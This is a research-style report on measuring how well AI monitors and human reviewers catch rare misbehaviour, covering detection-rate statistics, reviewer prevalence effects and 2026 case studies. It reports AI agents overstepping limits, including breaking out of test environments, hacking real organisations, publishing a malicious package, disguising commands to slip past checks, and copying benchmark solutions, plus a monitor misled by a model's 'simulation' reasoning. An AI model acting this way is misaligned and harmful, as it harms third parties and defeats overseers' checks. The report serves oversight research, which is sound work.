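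GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble those a misaligned model might make.

The first three figures matter because the losses multiply. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its sessions, its monitor flags 90% of the attacks in them, later filters pass on half of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they see. The whole system detects only 32% of attacks, although the company could truthfully publish a figure of 90%. The fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow, because nobody has a collection of real attacks to compare the synthetic ones with.

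Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask developers to report a similar figure, the share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor. It is one of their five indicators for monitoring a model's reasoning. They found that, up to mid-October 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had disclosed all five, though each indicator appeared in at least one company's disclosures.

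Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test to the developer, so that methods can improve and developers have less opportunity to game a fixed test. But the measured share of behaviour that evades a monitor then depends on which behaviours the test includes. A developer that uses easy synthetic cases will report a lower share than one that uses hard cases, even if their monitors are equally good. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that outsiders can't replicate the current private evaluations, and they want embedded evaluators or an independent verification body to repeat the audit with deeper access.

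### When the label concerns intent

A detection rate is even harder to measure if the target behaviour is defined by the agent's intent. Some classifiers look for deliberate misalignment, where the agent breaks a rule it knows about. Suppose an agent deletes a log file that recorded its own mistake. The label is clear if the agent has written that it wants to hide the mistake. Without that statement, the transcript could equally come from an agent tidying up old files.

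This ambiguity undermines the usual way of finding a monitor's weaknesses. If a monitor looks for stolen passwords, testers can search for attacks that send passwords out without raising an alarm. Each success is a clear miss by the monitor, because the testers can check whether the passwords left the network. But testers who try to evade a classifier of intent will start by removing the signs of intent. They end up with transcripts that the classifier doesn't flag and that nobody can confidently label as misaligned.

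A company can still test such a classifier on clear cases, including real ones it has found. But it will mostly have found cases that were easy to spot, so the measured detection rate will be too high. The classifier may be worth running to find examples, but the company should define the target behaviour by what the agent does if it needs a detection rate to support a decision.

### Estimating frequency from alarm counts

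If a company knows both of the monitor's error rates, it can in principle work back from the number of alarms to the base rate. Solving the earlier formula for the share of sessions with an alarm, $a = pd + (1-p)f$, for $p$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{a-f}{d-f}$$

It works well for common behaviour. In the earlier example of cheating coding agents, 375 alarms in 1,000 sessions give an estimate of (0.375 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 25%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

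In the million sessions, the formula gives the correct estimate of 10 cases if there are exactly the expected 1,009 alarms. But only 9 of those alarms are true, and the count varies at random with a standard deviation of about 32. A count one standard deviation lower would give an estimate of −26 cases. The 95% interval around the correct estimate runs from −59 to 79. A model that never misbehaved would still set off at least 1,009 alarms about 40% of the time.

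The calculation also assumes that the company knows the false-alarm rate exactly. An error of 1% in that rate, such as 0.00101 instead of 0.001, changes the expected count by 10 alarms, more than the 9 the company is looking for. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 9 alarms per million sessions would take about 12 million harmless sessions. Someone would also have to confirm that those sessions were harmless, which is the problem the monitor was meant to solve.

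More sessions help, but slowly. Suppose the overseer wants to tell this model from one that never misbehaves, with evidence worth a likelihood ratio of 20, or 4.3 bits. With a known false-alarm rate, the average evidence from counting alarms is:

$$\text{bits per session} \approx \frac{p^2(d-f)^2}{2f(1-f)\ln 2}$$

For the running monitor, this is about 0.00000006 bits, so the overseer needs about 74 million sessions.

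If people review every alarm without error, about 330,000 sessions are enough. A single confirmed case proves that the model misbehaves. If reviewers confirm no cases, each session adds about $pd/\ln 2$ bits of evidence that the model is not the kind that misbehaves once in 100,000 sessions, about 220 times as much as the alarm count provides. The 330,000 sessions produce about 330 alarms, which cost about $17,000 to review at $50 each.

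Reviewing alarms has a greater advantage when the behaviour is rarer, because the evidence from counts shrinks with the square of the base rate, while the evidence from reviews shrinks only in proportion to it. If the behaviour were ten times rarer, the overseer would need 7.4 billion sessions without reviews and 3.3 million with them.

Reviews also give a usable estimate of how often the behaviour occurs. If reviewers confirm 9 cases in the million sessions, dividing by the detection rate of 0.9 gives an estimate of 10 cases, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 19. The false-alarm rate doesn't enter this calculation.

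### What a clean record shows

Suppose a company reviews every alarm in $N$ sessions and confirms no case. The chance that a given session contains the target behaviour and the company finds it is $pd$, so the chance of a clean record is $(1-pd)^N$. The rule of three then gives, with 95% confidence:

$$p < \frac{3}{N\,d}$$

If a company detects nothing in a million sessions and its detection rate $d$ is 0.9, it can conclude that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 3.3 sessions per million. This $d$ has to be the detection rate of the whole system, including filters and reviewers. For the company whose system detects 32% of attacks, the limit is 9.3 per million. At a detection rate of 1%, it would be 300 per million.

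If the company doesn't know the detection rate, a clean record doesn't limit how common the behaviour could be. A monitor that can't detect the behaviour will produce a clean record regardless. Running more sessions doesn't help, because if the detection rate may be zero, its product with the number of sessions $N$ may also be zero, however large $N$ is.

Confidence in a model's safety has a similar limit. Suppose an overseer thinks it equally likely that a model never steals data or that it does so once in 10,000 sessions, and sees a 20% chance that the monitor can't detect this kind of theft. If the model does steal, about 100 thefts are expected in a million sessions, and a working monitor would almost certainly detect some of them. If the monitor detects none, then almost certainly either the model never steals, which had a 50% chance at the start, or it steals and the monitor can't detect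 it, which had a 10% chance. The probability that the model steals therefore falls from 50% to about 17%. Another billion sessions without a detected theft would leave it there, but a better test of the monitor could lower it further.

A clean record also applies only to the model and the kind of work that produced it. When the company replaces the model, it has to start counting again unless it has good reason to think the new model behaves like the old one.

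### Auditing sessions without an alarm

A company can look for missed cases directly by having people read a random sample of silent sessions. This doesn't rely on synthetic cases, but it takes a very large sample. If reviewers read 10,000 silent sessions and find nothing, then by the rule of three there could still be up to 300 missed cases in the million. With 9 cases found through alarms, the detection rate could be as low as 3%. Showing that the rate is at least 50% would take about 330,000 silent sessions and cost about $17 million.

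Random audits are better at finding common behaviour that the monitor misses entirely. If agents do something harmful in 1 session in 1,000 and the monitor never flags it, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Reviewing that many sessions is feasible, and one example may be enough for the developer to see what is wrong with the monitor.

Reviewers can improve their chances of finding missed cases by reading more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold. To keep the estimate correct, they have to weight each case they find by one divided by the probability that they would read it. If they read 1% of low-scoring sessions and find one missed case there, it counts as 100.

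Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, build a method on this weighting. An AI system makes a series of decisions, each with a confidence score. An auditor checks every decision with a score below a threshold and a random share $\gamma$ of the rest. Whenever the auditor finds an error, the method adjusts the threshold, so that the share of errors that escape auditing approaches a chosen target. The gap between the actual share and the target is at most:

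$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the adjustments and $n$ is the expected number of errors. The guarantee holds regardless of how errors arise or whether the scores are good, as long as the auditor is always right.

The guarantee is too loose to be useful for rare behaviour. With 10 cases in the million sessions and spot checks of 1%, the formula allows a gap of more than 10, even though the share can't exceed 1. The running monitor misses about one case, and spot checks would have a 1% chance of finding it. The weighted estimate of missed cases is then correct on average but useless for any single million sessions, because it would usually be 0 and occasionally 100.

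Gibbs and colleagues say their guarantees may be weak when errors are rare, and offer a version that limits missed errors as a share of all decisions. That version works with few errors, but in the running example a company could meet a target of 1 missed case per 10,000 sessions without auditing anything, because the behaviour is ten times rarer than that. The method is a good choice for common errors. In their safety tests, where people had judged 21% and 30% of the responses unsafe, it kept close to its targets while saving a lot of auditing.

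### Forecasting rare behaviour from tests

Another way to estimate frequency is to measure how close a model comes to misbehaving in tests where it behaves safely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model's output is partly random. A query that usually gets a safe answer might get a dangerous one in 1 of 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. The base rate, as used in this report, is the average elicitation probability over all the queries the model receives, and a few queries may account for most of it.

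Most of the risk comes from the queries with the highest probabilities, and a large deployment will include more extreme queries than a small test. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in $n$ exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory allows only three shapes for the upper end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Gumbel, for a transformed version of the probabilities, which gives:

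$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest values in the test, then calculate $Q(n)$ for the number of queries expected in deployment.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. The natural logarithm of the threshold shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, a developer who has seen no dangerous answers could forecast that 1 query in 10,000 will exceed 0.2% and 1 in 100,000 will exceed 1.7%.

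To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used small samples to forecast the highest probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values.

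They also forecast a model's power-seeking and similar choices under different system prompts, which are instructions from its developer. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than the alternative. The questions were multiple-choice, so the model only had to pick one of two actions.

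The method has limits that matter for monitoring agents. The forecasts extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source. In real use, the queries can come to differ from the test queries as attackers adapt or users find new uses for a model. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues also calculated the probability of a particular dangerous sentence or keyword directly from the model. For a harmful act in a long agent session, a developer would usually have to run the session many times and count how often the act occurs. A hundred runs without the behaviour show only that its probability is below 3%, and running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 sessions.

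Still, the forecasts can give warning of a behaviour before it happens, while a clean record only puts an upper limit on how common it has been. A developer who has the resources for the repeated runs should use both.

### The "verification tax"

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, claims a general limit on auditing AI systems that rarely make errors. The mathematics concerns calibration, which is whether a model that is 90% confident is right 90% of the time. If the model's error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the auditor has $m$ examples with known answers, the smallest achievable error in measuring average miscalibration is, up to constants and a logarithmic factor:

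$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $L$ limits how abruptly miscalibration can change with the model's confidence. An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test gets a smaller error, about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$.

Wang also derives a threshold at $m\varepsilon \approx 1$, or about one expected error in the labelled sample. Below it, an auditor can't detect miscalibration as large as the error rate itself. As with the rule of three, this is because a model with twice the stated error rate would probably also show no errors in so small a sample. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the auditor would need at least about 100,000 labelled examples.

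The result applies if the overseer treats the monitor's score as a probability, for example by investigating every session that scores above 0.005%. It shows how hard it would be to check that such scores are accurate. The number of sessions a company needs to estimate the base rate, detection rate or false-alarm rate comes from the simpler calculations above, not from this result.

The experiments add little evidence about rare behaviour because they used question-answering benchmarks on which the models were wrong at least 4% of the time. One model is listed with a 100% error rate on a benchmark with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%, so the scoring was probably faulty. The abstract also reports that a model's confidence failed to predict its miscalibration 80% of the time, but the results section gives 89%.

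Wang also argues that no evaluation without true labels can measure calibration, even with a highly capable language model as the judge. The proof compares two imaginary worlds in which the questions and the model's answers are identical but different answers are correct, so no judge could tell the worlds apart. But a judge that can work out the right answer, or check whether a password left the network, in effect supplies labels, even if some are wrong. The argument does apply to a company that only compares monitors with one another, since two monitors that miss the same kind of harm will both classify a harmful session as harmless.

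## What have monitors told overseers in practice?

A company learns about a dangerous action only if the person who reviews the alarm recognises the action as dangerous. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. But Gaube and colleagues warn that human overseers can overlook bad outputs or fail to intervene effectively, and psychologists have found that people are especially likely to miss things they rarely see.

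### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-ray images of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the searchers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the pictures did, they missed 30%. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

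About 0.9% of the running monitor's alarms are true, so its reviewers are in nearly the same position as the searchers who missed 30%. If they also missed 30%, they would recognise 6.3 of the 9 true alarms, and the overall detection rate would fall from 0.9 to 0.63. At a loss of $1,000,000 per case, the 2.7 overlooked cases would cost $2.7 million, compared with about $50,000 to read all 1,009 alarms, so careful reviewing is worth a lot of money.

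The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were clearly visible.

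Unlike in the clinic, the radiologists in the later session also knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. The sample included only 50 cancers, so the true miss rate in the clinic could be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

The effect seems to arise partly because people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20%) than in the later session (27%), although this difference could be due to chance. A positive report was about equally informative in both settings (likelihood ratios of 3.5 in the clinic and 3.3 in the later session), but a negative report was much less reassuring in the clinic (0.38 against 0.16).

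Demanding stronger evidence makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but it is a mistake for people who review alarms about dangerous behaviour, because missing such behaviour does far more harm than a false alarm.

Another part of the effect may come from haste. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), 20 young adults looked for tools among everyday objects. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer. The table shows the share of tools they missed:

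| Pictures with a tool | No correction possible | Correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often notice a rare target just after they have answered "absent" out of habit. A key that let people correct their last answer clearly helped, but the claim that it removes the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, is too strong. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, and a group of ten people is too small to show that this rise was chance.

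Slips of this kind are also less likely in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff point out that their participants answered in under three seconds, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Someone reading an agent's transcript works at a pace closer to a radiologist's, so a correction key would probably help less.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a third explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched, and attribute most misses of rare targets to this. If they are right, shorter shifts might help reviewers more than extra time per alarm.

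The effect has appeared in many other tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists road hazards, baggage images and skin lesions among them. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. Evans and colleagues also cite laboratory work by Gur and others in which the frequency of disease didn't change the area under radiologists' ROC curve. The radiologists could still have missed more cases when disease was rare, because a stricter threshold would move them to a different point on the same curve.

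Reviewers may be most likely to miss kinds of misbehaviour that are rare even among true alarms. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players had a 92% detection rate for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but a 27% rate for 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Unless the rare items were also harder to see, the players had learned which items to expect. A reviewer who has seen many agents cheat on tests could similarly overlook the first agent that copies its own weights, the numbers that define the model.

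### Alarm fatigue

The prevalence effect concerns people who overlook what they are looking for. Alarm fatigue occurs when people stop taking alarms seriously after seeing many false ones, as Axelsson feared security officers would.

AI companies have published too little to settle how much overseers learn from monitors in practice. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faults in training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. A fault might let the model earn its reward by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

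Fatigue may not be why reviewers dismissed flags. Unclear criteria or lack of time could explain the dismissals equally well. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, which put reviewers under pressure. Faults were also common, so reviewers who assumed that nearly every flag was false would have been badly mistaken. During a month-long freeze that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments and reinstated them only after fixing them.

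Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise. Both changes should help regardless of why reviewers wrongly dismiss flags, but to measure how often they do, the company would need someone else to recheck a sample of the dismissals.

### Inserting known cases

Airports use fake threats to keep screeners alert. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and measures their performance.

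Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether inserted targets help people find real ones. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added displays with a known T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the other Ts, and false alarms stayed rare.

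In a second experiment, participants looked for both a T and an O, and the inserted displays helped more with whichever letter they contained more often. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that participants looked more readily at items that resembled the frequently inserted letter, though they didn't inspect more items. The benefit seems to come from making that letter feel common, and a final experiment suggested that feedback alone doesn't explain it.

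An AI company could do the same with synthetic transcripts. If it added 100 harmful ones to the running monitor's 1,009 alarms, about 10% of the alarms would be true instead of 0.9%, and the extra reviews would cost $5,000. The company would also learn how often its reviewers recognise harmful transcripts. If they recognised 70 of the 100, their true recognition rate for such transcripts would be between 60% and 78%, a narrower range than the 9 real cases alone could give.

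The results of Becker and colleagues also suggest the main limit of this method, which is that reviewers who see many synthetic password thefts may get better at spotting only password theft. A company therefore needs to insert many kinds of misbehaviour, but it can only insert kinds that someone has thought of. Reviewers must also be unable to tell synthetic transcripts from real ones, or the measured recognition rate will be too high.

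How many cases to insert depends on the purpose. Evans and colleagues wanted to measure normal performance, so they inserted cancer cases slowly enough that cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of cases instead of 0.3%. A company that wants to improve performance has to insert enough cases to change what reviewers expect. It also has to keep inserting them, because the measured rate applies only while the extra cases are in the queue.

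Other remedies have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several that didn't reduce the prevalence effect, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. The bursts also raised false alarms, though for an AI company an unnecessary second look matters much less than a missed case.

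Having two people check everything has given mixed results in experiments, but it may work as well as inserting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases gave no better sensitivity than double screening. In the running example, a second reader for every alarm would cost another $50,000. If the second reader also missed 30% of cases, independently of the first, together they would miss 0.8 cases instead of 2.7. However, inserting cases also lets the company find out how many cases its readers miss.

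### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said that a monitor based on its model GPT-5.4 Thinking covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The monitor read everything an agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

According to IT Brief UK, a trade publication, the system had been running for five months by then and had covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alarm. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

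That is at most about 1 alarm in 10,000 sessions, a tenth of the running monitor's rate. At roughly seven alarms a day, people can read each one carefully. OpenAI also learned of behaviour through the monitor that it might not have discovered otherwise, such as agents disguising commands to get past other checks and agents trying to upload files to the public internet.

These figures don't give the monitor's precision. Many of the 1,000 alarms came from employees deliberately testing the system. Such tests work like inserted cases and may keep reviewers alert, but counting them as true alarms would overstate the monitor's precision on ordinary work. Calculating that precision would require knowing how many of the remaining alarms reviewers confirmed.

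The figures also can't show how much the monitor missed. It flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, but GovAI objected that those cases may have been easy to catch. OpenAI also had no real cases of scheming to test it on.

The March figures also covered only coding agents that employees used in their daily work, so they were no guide to how a model would behave in a cybersecurity test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

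### Anthropic's search for unauthorised access

The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude, its AI model, could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

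In each case, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

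Anthropic began its search on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The July search missed a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had left out a batch of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It scanned the batch and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January.

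Anthropic then ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. In the second stage, Claude read the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

A cheap first filter can establish little by itself. The four incidents involved seven runs. If each run corresponds to one transcript, about 1 in 1.3 million flagged transcripts was a real case. The filter still cut the search about 52-fold, or 5.7 bits for each case it kept. Having people read the flagged transcripts at $50 each would have cost $460 million, so a model had to read them as a second stage. To leave people with no more than 1,000 transcripts, that model could wrongly flag only about 1 in 9,200.

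The base rate depends heavily on what one counts. Unauthorised access occurred in 1 of about 23,500 runs in the July search, but in only 1 of about 69 million transcripts in the wider one, which included many tests unrelated to hacking and logs from training and subordinate agents. The higher rate is a better guide to the risk of running such a cybersecurity test, but neither is a good guide to ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything.

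### Why the scans don't give a detection rate

The wide scan found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence about how many unknown ones it would find. Finding four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%. The four incidents were also very similar, because they all happened in tests built by the same outside company. Anthropic knew about all of them before it designed the scan, so it could choose to look for signs it knew were present.

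Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same method applies to two searches for incidents. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is:

$$\frac{\text{found by search 1} \times \text{found by search 2}}{\text{found by both}}$$

The earlier searches and the wide scan found the same four incidents, so the estimate is that there are no others. But the searches were far from independent. They looked for similar things, and in the wide scan Anthropic used Claude to judge transcripts written by other versions of Claude. If there were four more incidents of a kind that Claude tends to excuse, both searches would have missed them and the estimate would be the same.

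The July search missed the fourth incident because nobody had included its transcript among those searched, so even a monitor with a perfect detection rate would have missed it.

An investigation by other people using other methods would be a more independent second search. METR has agreed to carry one out, and Anthropic says METR will have wide access to staff and transcripts, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Earlier outside checks were much narrower. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment of one part of Anthropic's August report. They describe the assessment as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of that report.

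METR (2026) also searched its own tests and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. How reassuring this is depends on which transcripts the scan covered and whether it would have caught the incidents at Anthropic. METR promised more detail later.

### Monitors that believe the model

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. Its new monitors that can block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that monitor its coding product in autonomous mode would have blocked two.

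A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact did worse. It caught three of the four incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. This miss is concerning because the same reasoning that let the model continue its attack also misled the monitor.

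People too can rely too heavily on what a model says it believes. In July, Anthropic's staff concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, they thought its reasoning had been biased towards believing this, despite plenty of evidence that the targets were real. They had rerun the model, Mythos 5, from points within the incident and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

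A monitor trained to distrust talk of simulations might have missed the fourth incident. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this model never described its surroundings as a simulation. The model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and considered that they might belong to an outsider in only 1%.

Some monitors don't depend on what the model writes. In July 2026, unusual network traffic alerted the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in one of the institute's tests. A network monitor records which machines an agent contacts, so no argument in the transcript can change its output. But its operators must define clearly which traffic is allowed. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic notes, so a filter for signs of internet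 access would have flagged both permitted and unauthorised activity.

### Sessions that no monitor reads

A monitor that reads only a sample of sessions misses most rare cases, however good it is. ai.rud.is (2026), a personal blog, lists the sampling rates in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company's monitors read all reasoning from its common agent software, 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, and 5% of another category of reasoning that involves tools.

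If the example monitor checked only 5% of the million sessions, it would catch an average of 0.45 of the 10 cases, for an overall detection rate of 4.5%. Precision would still be 0.9%, because true and false alarms would fall in the same proportion, so reviewers would notice only a smaller workload. For behaviour that occurred in 1 session in 1,000, a 5% sample would still produce about 45 true alarms.

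The loss is smaller if the monitor samples pieces of sessions instead of whole sessions. If 20 separate pieces contain evidence of an agent's misbehaviour, a 5% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. The chance is still 5% for a single decisive act.

A monitor can also be off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological and chemical weapons didn't run on conversations with the contractors who rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

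When a monitor isn't running, the lack of alarms is no evidence of whether dangerous behaviour occurred, but the lack of false alarms can reveal that the monitor has failed. At the running monitor's false-alarm rate, 133 million harmless exchanges would produce about 133,000 alarms, so a complete absence of alarms should have raised concern. This check works only if someone counts the alarms separately for each source of traffic. Regularly sending a known harmful request through every channel is a more direct test, and a single request that raised no alarm would be enough to prompt an investigation.

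### Looking for misbehaviour that nobody has defined

All of these monitors look for behaviour their developers had in mind. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) shows how a model can miss a new kind of misbehaviour. On a coding benchmark, some agents had found the official solution in the project's version history and copied it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 such an action, the model called it a routine step. It recognised the problem only after reading a report that described the exploit.

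Their tool, Hodoscope, doesn't decide whether an action is bad. It looks for actions that one group of agents takes more often than others and shows them to a person. A language model first summarises each action without the details of the task. A second model turns the summaries into points on a map, where similar actions lie close together. For each group $g$, the tool then compares the density of points at each place with the average density for the other $K-1$ groups:

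$$\Delta_g(x) = f_g(x) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{h \neq g} f_h(x)$$

A person looks at examples where this difference is large. On the coding benchmark Commit0, one model stood out for browsing the version history. It was copying the original code, like the agents on the other benchmark, through a loophole nobody had known about. After the maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four others lost about 12 points each.

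Zhong and colleagues don't report precision or a detection rate, because the tool produces suggestions for a reviewer instead of verdicts. They measure how many actions a person has to read before finding a bad one:

| Test | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench (coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating) | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench (one model with access to future solutions) | 3 | 29 |

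The evidence for the central idea, comparing groups, is mixed. When the researchers removed only this comparison, the first bad action still came first on Commit0 and fourth on SWE-bench. On ImpossibleBench, its average position rose to 62, with large variation between trials. Grouping similar actions and sampling from dense areas seems to account for much of the benefit on Commit0 and SWE-bench.

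The misbehaviour in these tests was also common enough that a reviewer reading actions in random order would find it within a hundred. If 10 sessions in a million were bad, the reviewer would have to read about 91,000 in random order to find the first. Even if Hodoscope cut that by a factor of 23, the reviewer would still have to read about 4,000 sessions, compared with about 100 of the running monitor's alarms. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because ten isolated cases would hardly change the density of points anywhere on the map.

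Hodoscope is more useful for finding out what to monitor. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of the cheating it had uncovered to the instructions of language-model monitors, the AUROC of weaker monitors rose by up to 6.5 points. A company could use Hodoscope to discover a new kind of misbehaviour while it is still common in tests, then describe it to its ordinary monitors before it appears in real use.
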